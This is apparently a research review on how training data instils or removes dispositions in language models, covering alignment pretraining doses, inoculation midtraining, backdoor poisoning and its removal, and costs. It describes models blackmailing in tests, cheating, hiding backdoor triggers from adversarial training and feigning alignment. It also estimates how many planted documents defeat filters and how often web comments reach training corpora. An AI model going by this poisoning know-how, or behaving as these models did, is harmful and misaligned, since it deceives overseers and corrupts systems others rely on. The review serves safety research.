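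O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* that too large a dose can do harm. They worked at Geodesic Research, a non-profit that continues the work of Tice and colleagues, and used Nemotron 3 Super, an open Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters that Geodesic Research considers roughly as capable as o4-mini. An earlier finding from Tice and colleagues' project shaped their approach. Kyle O'Brien reports that alignment pretraining in that project had not protected models against emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on risky advice.

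The team therefore tried to confine bad behaviour to a special mode, named by a new token added to the model's vocabulary. It trained the model on documents saying that AI systems may misbehave in this mode for research purposes but stay well behaved elsewhere. The main dose was 300 million tokens of these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. After training the model on ordinary conversations, the team fine-tuned it on 18,447 examples of risky advice, with an instruction saying that the model was in the special mode. It then tested the model without that instruction.

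When fine-tuned with the same instruction but without the documents, the model gave risky advice 49 per cent of the time and misaligned answers 41 per cent of the time on broader tests. With the documents, these rates were 21 and 17 per cent. The model still learned harmless features of the same examples, such as answering in German.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained nine models on 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens of these documents, keeping all other settings fixed.

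| Tokens of documents | Risky advice | Misalignment on broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | little effect | little effect |
| 300 million | 26% | 19% |
| 1.8 billion | 38% | 26% |

The 300-million-token model in this sweep was a fresh run on a new sample of documents. It scored 5 and 2 points worse than the main model with the same dose, which gives a rough idea of the variation between runs, and the rise at 1.8 billion tokens is larger. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn conditions and negations poorly from documents. Every document describes an AI misbehaving and adds that this happens only in the special mode, and with enough of them the model may learn the misbehaviour better than the condition. If so, the best dose depends on the kind of document, and stories that show good behaviour might not have such an upper limit.

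The effect did not change steadily with model size either. The method did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model of the same family. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced misalignment on the broader tests but not noticeably on risky advice. The team had tuned the dose and the choice of documents only for the middle size, so the results cannot show whether larger models need more tokens. However, a dose that works in one model may fail in a model four times smaller or larger.

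Inoculation prompting takes far fewer resources than training on the 300 million tokens of documents, but it reduced risky advice more in fine-tuning and did about equally well on the broader tests. A developer adds an instruction to the training examples telling the model that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice, then removes the instruction before using the model. The instruction gives the model an explanation for the bad answers other than its own character.

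The special mode's effect also appeared without the new token. Risky advice rose from 21 per cent to between 38 and 51 per cent when the test prompt described the model as being in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode. Dubiński and colleagues had seen the same effect when a coding format brought back misalignment that ordinary questions did not reveal.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

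Four of these projects followed a model through reinforcement learning, each with a different kind of reward.

OpenAI's experiment rewarded correct solutions. As training went on, the copy given aligned documents and the copy given none stayed level or got slightly worse on Tice and colleagues' questions. All three copies improved on every conversation test except blackmail. OpenAI interprets the results to mean that, on tests unlike the training documents, more reinforcement learning mattered more than which documents the model had started with.

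Baines and colleagues trained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on 190 million tokens about the charter and compared it with a control trained on unrelated text. After supervised fine-tuning, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over the control. The reinforcement learning rewarded the right choice in trading tasks where the charter and profit agreed. After reinforcement learning in which the model answered directly, the gain was 8 points and both models mostly chose profit. When the model could reason before answering, the gain was moderate before reinforcement learning and slightly smaller afterward.

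The reward in that experiment did not contradict the charter, since the model could earn it by trying either to follow the charter or to minimize cost. One possible explanation is that finding the cheapest crew is a simpler rule than applying seven clauses in order, so the model learned it first and the reward then gave it no incentive to learn the other. The model had not forgotten the documents, because its written reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word before it chose the cheapest crew.

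In the most encouraging result, from Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from documents and from better example conversations did not fade during reinforcement learning, and that alignment kept improving. According to a summary of their post on the blog ice-ice-bear (2026), the team used small, Haiku-class models and training tasks chosen to make them harmless. The models that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout on all three measures. But a reward for harmlessness pushes in the same direction as the documents, so this test is easier to pass than one that rewards only programming. Geodesic Research similarly criticises the test for not imitating reinforcement learning that works against alignment.

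In the harshest test, O'Brien and colleagues rewarded their model for giving dangerous advice. Without any countermeasure, misalignment rose almost to its maximum, on the trained task and on broader tests. When the model was midtrained on documents covering several kinds of bad behaviour, misalignment stayed near zero in every run while the special mode was off. Inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. But it worked better than midtraining in a second version of the task, which also rewarded the model for following detailed formatting instructions. There, the midtrained models became more misaligned when a question came with such instructions. Documents covering a single kind of bad behaviour only slowed the spread of misalignment, and those about harmless habits, such as turning every conversation to baking, failed to prevent it.

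Hu and colleagues' backdoors also survived reinforcement learning, but the tasks never involved the cue. Reinforcement learning is more likely to change a disposition, because a disposition is supposed to operate in the tasks being rewarded. The four experiments are too different to support a firm rule, but they suggest that the reward affects what survives more than the amount of data does. Baines and colleagues' model lost most of the effect of 190 million tokens under a neutral reward, while O'Brien and colleagues' model kept the effect of 300 million tokens under a reward that opposed it.

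The table gathers the tests. Where a result has two figures, the first is without the documents.

| Study | Model | Tokens of documents | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about the size of o4-mini | 340 million | reinforcement learning on reasoning | Clear effect on questions like the documents, mixed in conversation, none in agents |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 41 million | supervised fine-tuning | 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data needed |
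| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash | not reported | supervised fine-tuning | Better on most of four safety tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude | 14 million, stories only | general conversations | Lower misalignment rate |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude | a larger set, with documents on the constitution | general conversations | Blackmail 65% to 19% |
| Baines and colleagues | Gemma 4, 26 billion | 190 million | supervised fine-tuning | 34 points more charter-following |
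| Baines and colleagues | Gemma 4, 26 billion | 190 million | reinforcement learning, neutral reward | 8 points more, without reasoning |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Nemotron, 120 billion | 300 million | supervised fine-tuning on risky advice | Broad misalignment 41% to 17% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Nemotron, 120 billion | 300 million | reinforcement learning that rewards risky advice | Near the maximum to near zero |

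The amounts of data differ by a factor of more than 20, and they do not rise with model size. Anthropic's 14 million tokens of stories had a measurable effect on a commercial model, whereas 340 million tokens had no measurable effect on OpenAI's agents. Differences between the tests explain part of this, since Anthropic measured blackmail and similar behaviour, and blackmail was the one conversation test on which OpenAI's aligned documents clearly gave better results than its misaligned ones.

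### The objection that pretraining matters little

If later training has this much influence, documents about AI may not be worth the effort in any quantity, as AI Futures Project argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group publishes forecasts about advanced AI, and critics had told it that stories about hostile machines might help create such machines. It replies that pretraining is a "minority influence" on a model's alignment and that both parts of post-training, teaching the model values and having it practice on hard problems, matter much more.

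The group's main evidence is how assistants behave. Claude acts like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained, not like the many film robots in its pretraining corpus. It shows an interest in animal welfare that is absent from most web text. Even its faults, such as flattery, look like behaviour that post-training rewarded by accident. The group also expects reinforcement learning's share of computation to grow from perhaps 1–10 per cent at the time of writing to about half by 2026. But it says it knows of no formal argument linking a stage's share of computation to its share of influence over values.

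The group also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats on its tasks. Claude cheated more as a result, but post-training that addressed its behaviour removed nearly all of the effect. The documents were concentrated and came late in training, so they had more influence than scattered pages in a pretraining corpus would have.

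The essay's first practical argument is that any one article is "a drop in the ocean" of text about AI. This is an informal version of the constant-share hypothesis. It would be false for a backdoor, which 250 documents can implant in a training corpus of any size tested. It is probably right for a general disposition, because thousands of other stories about good and bad machines compete with the new one. But the argument applies only to single articles, since a developer who adds hundreds of millions of tokens can change the balance of those stories.

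Readers replied to AI Futures Project that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining when it meets a situation its post-training did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues have since found evidence for this while investigating why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in tests. They concluded that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of an agent using tools. In those unfamiliar situations, the model reverted to what pretraining had taught it about how an AI in a dramatic story would act. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were tied to the name. Training on fourteen million tokens of stories about admirable AI systems, none of them about blackmail, then reduced the misbehaviour.

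Another reader pointed out that post-training may determine which trait a model acquires, while pretraining determines which other traits come with it. Wang and colleagues explained emergent misalignment this way. Pretraining would then have a large indirect influence even if post-training determines which character appears.

A third reply was that a capable model with bad goals from pretraining might pretend to be well behaved in post-training to keep those goals. The group answers that a model would acquire that kind of agency mostly from reinforcement learning, which would by then have replaced its earlier goals, though it concedes there could be complications.

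Geodesic Research accepts much of the objection. It too regards long reinforcement learning as perhaps the most critical source of misalignment, and says that alignment pretraining is not a "one-size-fits-all solution". But reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so a model that starts out unlikely to cheat produces fewer successful cheats to reinforce. On this view, the documents do not have to outweigh reinforcement learning token for token, because they only need to change the dispositions the model starts with. O'Brien and colleagues' results come closest to testing this idea, although their method changed how the model interpreted bad rewards rather than how often it earned them.

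### Untreated models also change with size

Tendencies related to risk also shift as models grow, even on ordinary data, which complicates comparisons between model sizes. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three corpora, with amounts of computation that varied a hundredfold. They measured the average probability the models gave to answers that express risky tendencies.

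Answers in favour of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more likely with more computation, but answers expressing scheming or resistance to correction did not. For each tenfold increase in computation, the probability of scheming answers changed by between −0.06 and +0.02 percentage points, depending on the corpus, and the probability of answers resisting correction fell by 0.03 to 0.39 points.

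Both the shifts and the models were small. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest amount of computation would be enough to train a compute-optimal model of about 900 million parameters. The models also had no post-training, and agreeing with a statement about power is very different from seeking power. Still, the results suggest that the tendencies grouped under "misalignment" do not all change together, so a larger untreated model may start out worse on one and better on another.

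The same study gives some evidence about whether model size or corpus size is responsible. Held and colleagues varied the two separately for regional varieties of English. A larger model changed the gaps between varieties, whereas more training text for the same model left them almost unchanged. They did not run this test on the risky answers. If the pattern holds there too, model size and corpus size would have different effects on the baseline as well as on the dose. An experiment on how the dose scales therefore needs an untreated copy of every model at every corpus size. Without one, researchers could mistake a shift in the baseline for a change in how strongly the model responds to the documents.

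## How easily is a disposition implanted by little data undone?

Most of the experiments so far measured how much data it takes to give a model a behaviour, and only a few measured how much it takes to remove one. How easily a behaviour is undone depends mainly on what the later data contains. Unrelated text usually weakens the behaviour slowly, while examples that contradict it can undo it with about as little data as it took to implant.

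### Clean data and corrective data

Souly and colleagues tried both kinds of data on their backdoors. About 5,000 poisoned examples had implanted the Pythia backdoor. Roughly 1,000 steps of clean pretraining, containing about a million examples or two billion tokens, only weakened it.

Because the decline was roughly logarithmic, removing the backdoor this way could take far more text than that. Suppose 1,000 clean steps lower the success rate by 30 percentage points. On a logarithmic curve, lowering it by 60 points would take a million steps, about seven times the length of Pythia's pretraining run. Nobody has checked whether the decline stays logarithmic for that long.

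Clean fine-tuning worked better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team fine-tuned the model on all the poisoned examples first, then on harmless conversations. After 100,000 of these conversations, it almost never complied with harmful requests on the cue, however many poisoned examples it had trained on. A few dozen poisoned examples had been enough to implant the behaviour when the team spread them through the data, so removing it took thousands of times more examples than implanting it. Llama may have lost the backdoor more easily than Pythia because it had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so losing the backdoor meant returning to that earlier behaviour. The Pythia test also used a very low learning rate, which slows forgetting.

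Souly and colleagues used answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour, and wrote corrective examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. They started with two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo that had learned the backdoor from 90 and 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples sharply weakened the backdoor, and 100 brought its success rate below 30 per cent, though not to zero. Implanting the same behaviour had taken 50 to 90 examples. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples brought the success rate almost to zero, whether or not the team had first fine-tuned the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

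Removing a backdoor in practice would probably take more corrective examples than it did in these experiments. The corrective examples did not have to include the cue, but whoever wrote them had to know that the hidden behaviour was answering in German. A developer who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know what it does. Souly and colleagues also suspect that OpenAI's service adjusts only a small set of added weights, which could make a backdoor learned there easier to remove than one learned in pretraining.

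### Sleeper agents and model size

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known earlier study of removal, Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, then gave them standard safety training. The backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on safe behaviour removed them best, especially from smaller models.

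The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, sometimes taught the Hubinger team's models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models then behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

Hubinger's team implanted its backdoors by fine-tuning, and later studies have tested whether backdoors from pretraining also last. The evidence is mixed on whether larger models retain implanted dispositions better. In Hu and colleagues' agents, backdoors lasted best in the largest model. But when Graf and colleagues implanted a company preference that needed no cue, fine-tuning on clean data removed more of it from larger models.

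The cue may explain the difference, but none of these studies measured how many corrective examples it takes to remove the same behaviour from models of different sizes.

### The compression argument

Developers have long known that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why, based on the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a token probability p, a program can encode that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. Training on several datasets is like compressing them together with one model of limited capacity. Such a model saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset best.

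Let D₁ be the pretraining corpus, D₂ the much smaller set of alignment data and D₃ some later fine-tuning data that is smaller still. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂. The central theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|

The vertical bars stand for the size of a dataset, and Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant". As later data is added, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour "elasticity".

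Olmo 3 was trained on about 6 trillion tokens before post-training and 45 billion in it, so its k is about 130. Tice and colleagues used a dose of 500 million tokens in their late-stage experiments. For that dose, k would be 1,100 in their own corpus and 12,000 in one the size of Olmo 3's. On this theory, a fixed dose becomes more fragile relative to the rest of the corpus as the corpus grows, and keeping k constant would require a constant share of the corpus. A fixed number of documents might therefore be enough to produce a behaviour, though making it last might take more documents as the corpus grows.

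### How far the theorem can be trusted

The formula gives only the ratio of the two rates, but the proof also contains an expression for each. Both rates fall as the corpus grows, dγ₂/dl roughly as 1/k and dγ₁/dl as 1/k². Taken literally, these expressions imply that the same later data should do less to disturb the effect of a fixed dose of data in a larger corpus, but the team's experiments suggest the opposite.

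Ji and colleagues also interpret the sign of γ inconsistently. They define γ as a constant minus the compressed length per token, so a higher value means better compression, but they treat the rise in γ that the theorem predicts as a loss of performance. The theorem therefore only weakly supports the direction of the effect, and the case for elasticity rests mostly on the experiments.

The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. It treats all the data as one pool that the model trains on in random order. Real models train on the fine-tuning data last, which gives it far more influence than its share of the tokens would suggest. In a single pool, a few hundred examples would have little effect among trillions of tokens, yet Paulo and colleagues made a model broadly misaligned with about 300. The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities of different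 texts follow the same heavy-tailed distribution in each. Ji and colleagues call this last assumption the main limitation of their theory.

The theory also applies better to general dispositions than to backdoors, because the rest of the training data rarely contains a backdoor's cue and so does not counteract the poisoned documents.

### Experiments on size and pretraining volume

In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. The later copies had a lower training loss for every model and dataset, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

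The second experiment comes closer to measuring how much data it takes to undo a disposition. The team trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a good behaviour, either writing positive film reviews or answering safely, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better but got worse faster, and the decline then slowed and levelled off. The same pattern appeared when the team taught the bad behaviour first, so it doesn't depend on which behaviour is desirable.

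The initial decline was faster in larger models among the 0.5-, 4- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, and a 72-billion-parameter version showed the same general pattern. The decline was also faster after more pretraining, in a test on checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, from 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens into its training.

Other explanations fit these trends too. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models learn more from the same harmful examples, which would produce a faster initial decline even without any pull towards pretraining. The TinyLlama checkpoints come from one small model at different points in its training, and a model with little spare capacity may have to lose some recent learning to learn something new. Because the later examples directly opposed the earlier ones, the experiments show how little opposing data it takes to reverse a behaviour, but not whether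 it would drift back after training on unrelated data.

### Benign fine-tuning and the drift that disappeared

Tice and colleagues tested how further training on unrelated data affected their alignment-pretrained models, and their conclusion changed between drafts. In a December 2025 draft, they continued training finished models on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models pretrained on ordinary web text or on misaligned documents returned to their misalignment rates from before post-training. The models pretrained on filtered text or aligned documents stayed aligned or improved. The team presented this as the first evidence of elasticity with realistic alignment data.

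The result did not hold up when the team repeated the test with more data and a slightly different mixture. They found no drift and added a note to the draft saying they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". In the February 2026 version, they trained on 728 million tokens in 1.86 million conversations, about six times the original amount. All the models kept roughly the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training, whatever text they had pretrained on.

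The failed replication supports the durability of alignment pretraining and weakens the case for elasticity, but the test was mild. The models had already trained on its multiple-choice questions in midtraining. Kyle O'Brien, a member of the team, notes elsewhere that researchers who leave such familiar data out of further training often find that their models forget earlier learning. A customer who fine-tunes a model on unfamiliar data might therefore cause more drift than the test did. The test also included no reinforcement learning, during which the effects of synthetic documents faded in some of the larger models.

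### A narrow dataset undoes the benefit

The same models did badly when the later data was harmful. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four models from their main experiment separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take part in dangerous sports. GPT-4o then graded the models' answers to general questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and the team counted those that were both coherent and clearly misaligned.

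Every model became broadly misaligned on every dataset, and no kind of pretraining gave consistent protection. Misalignment also rose substantially on the team's multiple-choice test. The 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents changed the model's default behavior, but not how easily narrow training could change it again.

Wang and colleagues' account of emergent misalignment would explain this, since training on aligned documents can make a good character more likely without removing the bad ones that fine-tuning on bad advice elicits. Filtering out text about AI would not help much either, because the model would still learn about malicious people from novels and forums.

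### Filtering makes ignorance durable

The effect of removing data from pretraining can last much longer when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. They measured what the models knew with harmless questions on related subjects.

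They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models still resisted learning it, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the best of the post-training safeguards.

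The difference is probably that an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, but only has to expose abilities that a fine-tuned model still has. According to earlier research that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues quote, fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over those abilities, so a little further training can bring them back.

A disposition isn't missing in this way. Tice and colleagues' filtered model had hardly any text about AI systems in its corpus, but it became misaligned after bad advice just as the others did. The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* is close because the unfiltered baselines in both papers had the same architecture and pretraining. Someone can also bypass filtering by putting the missing information in the prompt, and no defence that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt.

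Adding documents helped less than filtering in that study. Adding false versions of the biology texts to the last stage of pretraining made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts under attack, but gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone. In Tice and colleagues' work, adding good documents lowered misalignment rates much more than filtering did. The method that works best for changing a model's knowledge may therefore not work best for changing its dispositions.

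### Implanting and removal doses compared

The table lists each removal experiment beside the dose that produced the behaviour. Most of the removal figures are amounts the teams happened to test, so a smaller dose may be enough.

| Study | Behaviour and model | What produced it | Later data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | German on a cue, GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 examples | 100 corrective examples | Success rate below 30% |
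| Souly and colleagues | German on a cue, Pythia 6.9B | about 4,100 examples | 1 million clean examples | Weaker but still present |
| Souly and colleagues | German on a cue, Pythia 6.9B | about 4,100 examples | 2,000 corrective examples | Almost gone |
| Souly and colleagues | Harmful compliance on a cue, Llama 8B | about 30 examples | 100,000 clean examples | Almost gone |
| Ji and colleagues | Positive reviews or safe answers, 2 to 7 billion parameters | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | 100 to 2,000 opposing examples | Fast decline, then levelling off |
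| Tice and colleagues | Aligned choices, 6.9 billion parameters | 5.5 billion tokens | 728 million unrelated tokens | No clear change |
| Tice and colleagues | Aligned choices, 6.9 billion parameters | 5.5 billion tokens | One dataset of bad advice | Broad misalignment |
| O'Brien, Casper and colleagues | Missing biology knowledge, 6.9 billion parameters | Removing 8.4% of documents | 305 million tokens on the subject | Mostly still missing |

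Removing a backdoor with corrective data takes about as many examples as implanting it. With clean data, removal takes hundreds to thousands of times as many. In Tice and colleagues' results, by contrast, a general disposition took billions of tokens to instil but only a single small dataset to override. These two amounts are not directly comparable, because fine-tuning examples come last in training and are more concentrated than any pretraining documents.

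A larger dose may still make a behaviour more durable. Post-training undid less of the effect of Tice and colleagues' full dose than of their smaller one. But the smaller dose also came later, so timing may explain the difference.

### Easy to overwrite, easy to implant

Researchers who call a disposition fragile can mean that later training easily overwrites it or that an outsider can easily implant it. The first matters when someone can train the model further, such as the developer, a customer of a fine-tuning service or anyone who downloads a model with open weights. The second matters when someone can influence the model only by publishing text that a developer may collect for training.

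A backdoor takes little data to implant, since 250 documents were enough in every corpus that Souly and colleagues tested. It is easy to remove only if the developer knows roughly what to correct. Otherwise, clean post-training may leave it in place, as it did in Hu and colleagues' agents.

Alignment pretraining gives nearly the opposite result. An outsider trying to reverse it by publishing documents would have to change the balance of everything the corpus says about AI, which was up to 46.5 billion tokens in Tice and colleagues' case. When the team added 5.5 billion tokens of misaligned documents throughout training, the base model's misalignment rate rose by only 6 points. But someone with access to fine-tuning could cancel the benefit with one dataset of bad advice.

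These differences affect which protections are useful. Screening web text for planted documents helps against backdoors but doesn't stop a customer from fine-tuning a model on harmful examples. A company that keeps its weights private can check the data that customers submit for fine-tuning. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer do this, and a good disposition from pretraining lasts only until someone trains against it.

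## What would shaping dispositions cost at frontier scale, and who could do it?

Frontier developers rarely publish how much text they train on, so any estimate of costs at that scale has to start from an open model such as Olmo 3. That model's training used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining, though according to *Olmo 3* the 32-billion-parameter version stopped pretraining a little early, at 5.5 trillion. A further stage on long documents added 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter version and 100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter version.

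The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion parameters. Applying their 250-document figure to the larger Olmo 3 model extrapolates in both corpus and model size, and applying it to a frontier model extrapolates further.

### The price of writing the documents

Developers usually have a language model write the documents, so the price of a dose is mainly the price of the model's output. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its three GPT-6 models, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists V4-Flash at $0.66 per million output tokens, or double that at peak hours. The table counts only output tokens, at GPT-6 Luna's price.

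| Dose | Largest model that received it | Tokens | Share of Olmo 3's pretraining | Share of its midtraining | Price of writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents for a gibberish backdoor (Souly and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | 420,000 | 0.000007% | 0.0004% | $0.21 |
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | 8 billion | 5 million | 0.00008% | 0.005% | $2.50 |
| Stories about admirable AI systems (Kutasov and colleagues) | Claude, size unpublished | 14 million | 0.0002% | 0.014% | $7 |
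| Special-mode documents (O'Brien, Young and colleagues) | 120 billion | 300 million | 0.005% | 0.3% | $150 |
| Aligned documents, late (Tice and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 500 million | 0.008% | 0.5% | $250 |
| Aligned documents, throughout (Tice and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 5.5 billion | 0.09% | 5.5% | $2,750 |
| One per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining | untested | 59.3 billion | 1% | 59% | about $30,000 |

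These prices are for a single draft of each document. If a developer sends a 1,000-token instruction with every 740-token document, throws away half the drafts and has the model rewrite the others, the 500-million-token dose costs about $1,000 instead of $250. A model that writes better costs far more. GPT-6 Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens, so a single draft of the same dose costs $25,000, and one of 59.3 billion tokens costs about $3 million. The better model may be worth the extra money, since the animal-welfare study got quite different scores from documents written by different models.

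Prices are also changing fast. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 at $6 per million output tokens and cut the price to $1.20 five weeks later (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). GPT-6 Luna costs less than half the reduced price.

Time is not much of an obstacle either. DeepSeek lets a customer run 2,500 requests to V4-Flash at once. If each request produces 100 tokens a second, 500 million tokens take about half an hour and 59.3 billion take under three days.

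### Checking, testing and repeating

Some costs, such as human review, stay about the same however many tokens a developer adds, because people can judge a set of documents from a random sample whose size hardly depends on the size of the set. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online hostility to AI, needed 382 posts from a collection of 64,776 and 384 from one of 270,871 to estimate proportions to within 5 percentage points. Three people each reading 384 documents, at three minutes per document, would take about 58 hours in total. At $60 an hour, that costs about $3,500, or 14 times the price of writing the 500-million-token dose.

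Such a sample can miss rare faults. If one document in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 384 has only about a one-in-three chance of including any. A language model could read every document, but it may judge them badly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six models to find errors of fact and logic in machine-written text and code. The models' agreement with human readers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human readers agreed with one another at 0.92.

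Training runs cost much more than writing or checking. The Olmo 3 team needed about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips to train and evaluate its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. At that price, one midtraining run costs at most $37,000 and one pretraining run about $2 million. Trying four doses, with three runs of each, would cost about $440,000 if the documents went into midtraining and $23 million if they had to be spread through pretraining.

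Each model also has to go through post-training before anyone can tell whether the disposition lasts. The reinforcement learning that turned Olmo 3 into Olmo 3.1 took another 21 days on 224 chips and cost about $226,000. Developers can save money by testing on small models, but they then have to assume that the same dose works on a larger one. O'Brien, Young and colleagues found that their doses did not carry over reliably.

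### How the bill grows with the corpus

Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion tokens with a corpus of about 550 billion. Starting from that dose, the next table estimates how many tokens the same effect would take in larger corpora if the dose grows as D^γ, where D is corpus size. The last two rows are extrapolations from a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the last corpus is hypothetical.

| Corpus | Constant count (γ = 0) | In between (γ = 0.5) | Constant share (γ = 1) |
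|---|---|---|---|
| 550 billion tokens | 5.5 billion tokens, $2,750 | the same | the same |
| 5.93 trillion | 5.5 billion, $2,750 | 18 billion, $9,000 | 59 billion, $30,000 |
| 59.3 trillion | 5.5 billion, $2,750 | 57 billion, $29,000 | 593 billion, $297,000 |

If the dose stays a constant share of the corpus, the cost of writing it grows a hundredfold from the first row to the last. It shrinks as a part of the whole budget, though, because larger models need more computing per token while the price of a written token stays the same. Olmo 3 32B processed 1,960 tokens per second on each chip, so the computing for a million training tokens cost about 28 cents. A dose of 1 per cent adds half a cent of writing to each million tokens of the corpus, or about 1.8 per cent of the computing cost. By extrapolation, for a model ten times the size of Olmo 3 32B, the writing would come to about 0.2 per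 cent of the computing cost.

Space in the corpus is a tighter limit. If every disposition needed its own 1 per cent, 20 dispositions would fill a fifth of the corpus, and Tice and colleagues' models lost some ability at 1 per cent. A developer might avoid this limit by adding the data during a smaller training stage. One per cent of Olmo 3's midtraining is a billion tokens, which cost $500 to write, and the midtraining stage was the same size for both Olmo 3 models. We don't know whether a share of midtraining works as well as the same share of pretraining, because no one has varied the two separately.

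The doses may also contain far more text than the change requires. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures how short a program can be and still adapt a pretrained model to a task. The tasks covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, and for some of them a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. For comparison, 500 million tokens are roughly two gigabytes of text. The paper did not study dispositions, so the comparison only suggests that better-chosen documents could make the dose much smaller.

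### How good a filter would have to be

An outsider needs effort more than money, because most of what they publish may never reach a model. Suppose n planted documents would enter the corpus without filtering, and m are enough to implant the behaviour. To prevent the behaviour, a filter must remove more than a fraction 1 − m/n of the planted documents.

The answer depends on which scaling law holds. The first column of results assumes that 250 documents are still enough for Olmo 3's corpus. The second assumes that the number starts to grow in proportion to the corpus just beyond the range Souly and colleagues tested, which gives about 5,700 documents. The third uses the older assumption that the documents must make up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, or about 3.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens each. For models above 13 billion parameters, all three are extrapolations.

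| Planted documents | 250 are enough | 5,700 are needed | 0.1% share is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | remove more than 75% | no filter needed | no filter needed |
| 10,000 | remove more than 97.5% | remove more than 43% | no filter needed |
| 100,000 | remove more than 99.75% | remove more than 94.3% | no filter needed |

A filter can still be useful even if it rejects a lot of good text. If it wrongly rejects 1 per cent of Olmo 3's corpus, the developer loses 59 billion tokens and can replace them. It is harder to find a property that separates planted documents from ordinary ones.

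Having a cheap language model read everything is possible but expensive. At GPT-6 Luna's input price, reading 5.93 trillion tokens costs about $590,000, roughly a fifth of what it cost to train Olmo 3 32B. Screening has to come after the ordinary clean-up because raw collections are far larger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes starting from 245 billion web pages, which would cost more than $24 million to read at 1,000 tokens a page.

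### Does planted text reach a training corpus?

Graf and colleagues, who also ran the company-preference experiment, estimated how often a comment that someone leaves on a web page ends up in pretraining data. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

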